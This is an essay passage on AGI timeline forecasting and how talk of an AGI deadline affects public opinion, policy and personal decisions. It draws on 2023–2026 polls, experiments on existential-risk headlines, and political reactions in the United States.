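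Applying the same rule at the end of each year and adding up the results gives a score for a whole timeline. In the invented timeline, the chance that AGI has arrived is 8% by the end of 2026, 28% a year later, then 44% and 56%. If AGI arrives in 2029, the four scores are 0.0064, 0.0784, 0.1936 and 0.1936, which add up to about 0.47. A flat prediction of 2027 would score 2, because it would be completely wrong at the end of both 2027 and 2028. The flat prediction would score better than the timeline if AGI arrived in 2026 or 2027, but the forecaster gave that only a 28% chance.

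Knowing how the date depends on what people do would help most with decisions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that conditional questions are one of the remaining challenges. For example, when will AI automate AI research if governments restrict large training runs, and when will it do so if they don't? AI could easily answer hundreds of such questions, in many different wordings. Scoring the answers is harder, because nobody will see what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

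## What talk of a deadline does to public expectations and decisions

Most people hear only that AGI is coming soon, often from someone who runs an AI company, and hardly anyone outside the field reads a forecaster's full probability distribution. Critics of the deadline framing think the simple message is harmful because it diverts attention from what AI is already doing to people, makes resistance look pointless and gives governments a reason to race. Defenders of the framing think an early warning gives people time to prepare. Researchers have tested a few of these claims with polls and experiments, but the claims about governments rest mostly on quotations and single cases.

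### When the public expects human-level AI

In 2023 many Americans thought AGI was almost here. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, asked a nationally representative sample to guess how many years away various kinds of AI were. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports a median guess of two years for "general intelligence" and five years for human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence. People using the usual definitions would hardly expect general intelligence three years before human-level AI, or superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI, so many respondents probably weren't distinguishing between the terms. One in five respondents also thought that some AI systems were already sentient.

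A year later, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked a different question and got a more cautious answer. In *What does the public think about AI?*, they reported that 55% of American adults expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56% they had found the year before. If half the public expected human-level AI by 2028, as the Sentience Institute's median suggests, hardly anybody expected it between 2028 and 2039. More likely, the wording or the treatment of "don't know" answers explains the gap between the surveys.

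The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Its pollsters avoided the term AGI. They described "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds them at nearly everything, and asked when each would be developed. The options ran from "already exists" to "never". Respondents disagreed about the date and expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI, but very few chose "never" for either.

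The pollsters had also told people that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents thought it would. So people can read the central claim of a scenario like *AI 2027* and not believe it.

Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expect slower AI progress than the specialists do. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

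*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of the Swedish public, also found that expectations about AGI and uncontrollable superintelligence varied widely. Nearly half of the respondents belonged to a group that was mostly optimistic about AI and only modestly worried.

Some people think AI has already reached human level, so an announcement that it will do so by 2030 can't mean much to them. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, slightly more Americans said AI thinks better than the average human than said it thinks worse, and another 25% said the two were about equal.

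### How worried people are

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI many times in 2026, and how frightened people seem depends a lot on the question. The results below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), YouGov (2026) and Gallup (2026).

| Pollster | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
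| YouGov | 29 May to 1 June | Will everyone on Earth die if anybody builds superintelligence? | 22% agreed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Gallup | 2026 | Does AI do more harm than good, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 52% equal |
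| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

It is consistent for 73% to be concerned about human survival while only 22% agree with Yudkowsky, because a person who gives extinction a 5% chance can be "somewhat concerned" about it and still reject the claim that everyone will die. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw a moderate risk at about two thirds. Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll on the same subject under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which overstates the view of people who think a disaster is possible.

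The two questions about harm and good show how much the answer options affect the results. Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of each, and more than half did. Gallup has also asked the question for several years, which makes its trend more useful than any single figure. The share who saw more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so worry has returned to about its 2023 level.

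People also worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity (52% in a Quinnipiac poll) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

None of the questions in the table mentions AGI or a date. The September polls also came just after warnings about rogue AI agents. By then, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The polls show that people are worried, but they can't show how much of the worry comes from hearing that AGI is near.

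### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing harm today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosophical paper on risk, asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both. Researchers have tested whether people can care about both, which is partly an empirical question.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person in the main treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant,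 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. But people did not become consistently less concerned about present harms. In the February experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. Whichever headlines they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

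The May experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that experiment. If all 27 effects were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. The larger June experiment found no such drop, so the May result was probably noise.

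This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop an individual from worrying about bias, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can rate both dangers as serious, whereas a legislature has limited days for hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to regulators' attention and research funding. The experiments also tested only the immediate effect of a few headlines, while the public has heard about AGI for years.

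In autumn 2026, amid much talk of human extinction, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reported that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. Present harms clearly still mattered in politics, though nobody knows how much attention they would have received if AI leaders had never mentioned extinction.

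### What happens when the date changes

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the predicted date of job losses from AI in a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, whereas Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the date of the catastrophe. Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 and 2060, respectively. The control group got no date.

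UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found little sign that a near deadline mobilises people. Shorter timelines, even a forecast of 2026, generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but it didn't change which policies they wanted.

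Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the distant date more believable. That is possible, but a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Two groups of that size can easily differ by five percentage points by chance on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the date but could have missed a small one.

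Three earlier experiments by Zhang, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), similarly found that making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. By contrast, Golin and Rauh found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023) that American workers' policy preferences and plans at work did change with how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs to automation. These findings are consistent if people care about their own risk but do not connect general forecasts to it. For example, a truck driver may ignore a forecast of "transformative AI by 2030" but take notice when a local trucking firm buys a self-driving truck.

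There is little evidence on how predicted dates affect public opinion. Menon and Zhang's experiment concerned jobs rather than extinction, and was run in one country more than two years before the public arguments of 2026. People who were told in 2024 that transformative AI would arrive by 2026 had good reason to doubt it, and might react differently now that AI has solved famous mathematical problems. Menon and Zhang also didn't ask them whether they supported restrictions on AI companies' training runs, the policy that people who publicise near dates often want. Until somebody repeats the experiment with that question, neither campaigners nor critics can know whether a near date changes public support for regulating AGI.

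### AGI as the argument that ends all others

The AI Now Institute's "The AGI Mythology" deals more with governments and companies than with public opinion. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because building a machine that could solve every problem seems to take priority over solving any particular one. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so it would be better to build the data centres and let AI solve it.

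Schmidt's argument holds only if the extra data centres bring useful AI sooner, the AI finds ways of cutting emissions that people don't already have, and governments then adopt them. Schmidt thinks people fail at that last step. A better battery would help, but he can't use political failure as a reason to give up on present policies and then assume that it won't keep governments from adopting what the AI finds.

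The AI Now Institute makes a similar point about plans to rebuild the American government around AI that doesn't exist yet, and about the temptation to cut public funding for science if AGI is going to make the discoveries. In each case somebody gives up a working institution now for a benefit with no date and no account of how it will arrive. This is a serious objection to using AGI as an excuse, but it doesn't apply to people who expect AGI soon and still want to keep the laboratories open, since they lose nothing if the forecast is wrong.

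The institute's account of the race is less convincing. It thinks that warnings about all-powerful AI encourage the idea of an arms race with China, draw investment to AI companies and reduce the debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. It cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion public dollars in the 1980s, partly from fear of Japan, and is now widely regarded as a failure. But that happened before people talked about AGI, so rivalry between states and hopes of military advantage were evidently enough to start an expensive race without such talk.

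*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the link with investment. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The order of events fits this well, though the influence could run both ways.

Critics also fear that people who think AGI is inevitable will stop resisting it. Surveys show little sign of this. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 75% thought expert-level AI would be developed and only 15% thought somebody or something would prevent it, yet nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People who knew the most about AI's current abilities were the most likely to expect expert-level AI, at 86%, and were also more likely to favour strong regulation. In 2023, when the median American expected general intelligence in two years,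 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. These are correlations, and some people may have given up in ways a survey doesn't detect, such as not writing to their representatives. Still, if believing AGI is inevitable strongly discouraged people from resisting it, support for regulation and bans should be much lower.

The public doesn't seem to be demanding a race either. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If talk of AGI encourages a race, it probably does so by influencing company boards and government officials, an effect no experiment has tested.

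### A near date as a reason to slow down

Kokotajlo and his colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a near date. *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This argument depends heavily on the date. If superintelligence were fifty years away, governments would not need to delay it until 2040 and could wait to see which dangers turned out to be real.

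The example disproves the claim that a near deadline can only encourage people to build faster, but it doesn't show which reaction is more common. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, but someone who reads about a close race with China may decide either to slow both sides down or to make sure America wins. Kokotajlo has tried to win over policymakers in public discussions of the plan, including one with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

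Other people who want to stop AI development think the exact date is a distraction. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that most changes to a forecast make no difference to anyone who already has a strong plan, such as an indefinite pause until it is safe to continue. The leader adds that people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game, not because "the day and the hour" matter. The phrase echoes the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus tells his followers to be ready because nobody knows the day or the hour of the end. The campaigner likewise sees not knowing the date as a reason to be ready now.

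That is right for a policy that would be good at any date, but the value of many policies depends on timing. A government choosing between a two-year training programme for safety inspectors and an emergency law would want to know whether it has two years.

American politicians had begun to talk about AGI well before the autumn of 2026. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and laws. The hearing combined the two reactions, since a committee set up to compete with China was discussing how to restrain AI. Such a law would need to define AGI, and OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't settle on a definition in seven years.

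On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and repeated his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). A permanent ban doesn't depend on any date, but a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 makes it easier to persuade senators to attend a briefing.

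President Trump at first rejected the warnings, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

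Trump's tone changed more than his policy did. Public opinion may have prompted the change, since midterm elections were close and Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. But the private warnings, new models and diplomacy with China at the same time could also explain it.

### Savings, degrees and careers

Anecdotes about people who leave university, change careers or stop saving because they expect AGI can show that the belief sometimes affects people's lives, but not how often. Even vivid testimony may have little to do with AGI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway and taking his job. That is a reasonable worry about one technology, and he would have it whether or not anyone had predicted AGI.

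Golin and Rauh's finding about workers' plans is better evidence that fear of automation can affect private decisions. But they measured intentions, and many people who intend to retrain never do. A proper study of the deadline framing would follow people for years and compare those who expected AGI soon with similar people who didn't.

The arithmetic of such decisions is clearer than the evidence. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that savings will be useless by the time they retire, because AI has made everyone rich or killed everyone. Money saved today is then worth, on average, 70% of what it otherwise would be. That might justify saving a little less, but not stopping. AI could also take the person's job well before it makes anything else cheap, in which case savings would matter more. The deadline framing can do real damage because someone who hears only "AGI by 2030" is likely to treat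 the 30% chance as a certainty.

### False alarms and late preparation

Governments can err by preparing for AGI that doesn't come or by being unprepared if it does. The title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* sums up one way of comparing these mistakes: the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously.

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit and would avoid a loss of 20 units if AGI arrived by a certain date. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. A government can therefore prepare for AGI even if it thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive by that date, as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down.

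This reasoning is sound, but it can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. It also doesn't distinguish measures that would do little harm if they proved mistaken from those that would do more.

| Decision | If AGI is decades away | If AGI comes within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests for the most capable models | Some cost and delay, but still useful against today's hacking risks | Might reveal a danger in time |
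| A long pause in the largest training runs | People wait longer for new medicines and other benefits | Researchers gain time to make AI safe |
| Relaxing climate rules to build data centres | More emissions, with little to show for them | AGI may come slightly sooner, whether or not anyone is ready |
| Leaving a degree unfinished | Possibly lower earnings for decades | A few more years to spend on something else |

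The tests are easy to defend for almost any predicted date of AGI. The pause is a much harder choice, which depends on how likely AGI is to arrive soon and how much good a delay would do. People who relax climate rules or leave university because they expect AGI soon need to be quite sure of the date, because they lose a lot if it is wrong.

A false alarm may also make people less willing to listen next time. In the invented example, suppose that if AGI doesn't arrive by the stated date, there is still an 80% chance that it comes later. Suppose too that people who remember the false alarm then prepare a tenth less effectively, which costs 2 of the 20 units. If p is the chance of AGI by the stated date, warning people now is worthwhile when

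20p > 1 + (1 − p) × 0.8 × 2

Loss of trust raises the probability p needed to justify the warning from 5% to about 12%, which is still far below 50%.

It is hard to say how much trust people who predict a date for AGI lose when they miss it. Company heads have little to lose, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they trusted the leaders of AI companies not much or not at all. Independent forecasters have more to lose. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that a very near date also gains them little with the general public, so a campaigner who announces "AGI in 2027" to voters may be risking later credibility for almost no benefit.

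Forecasters can limit the loss of trust by including a probability in their warnings, such as a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. Weather forecasters do this every day, and people who take an umbrella don't feel cheated when it stays dry.
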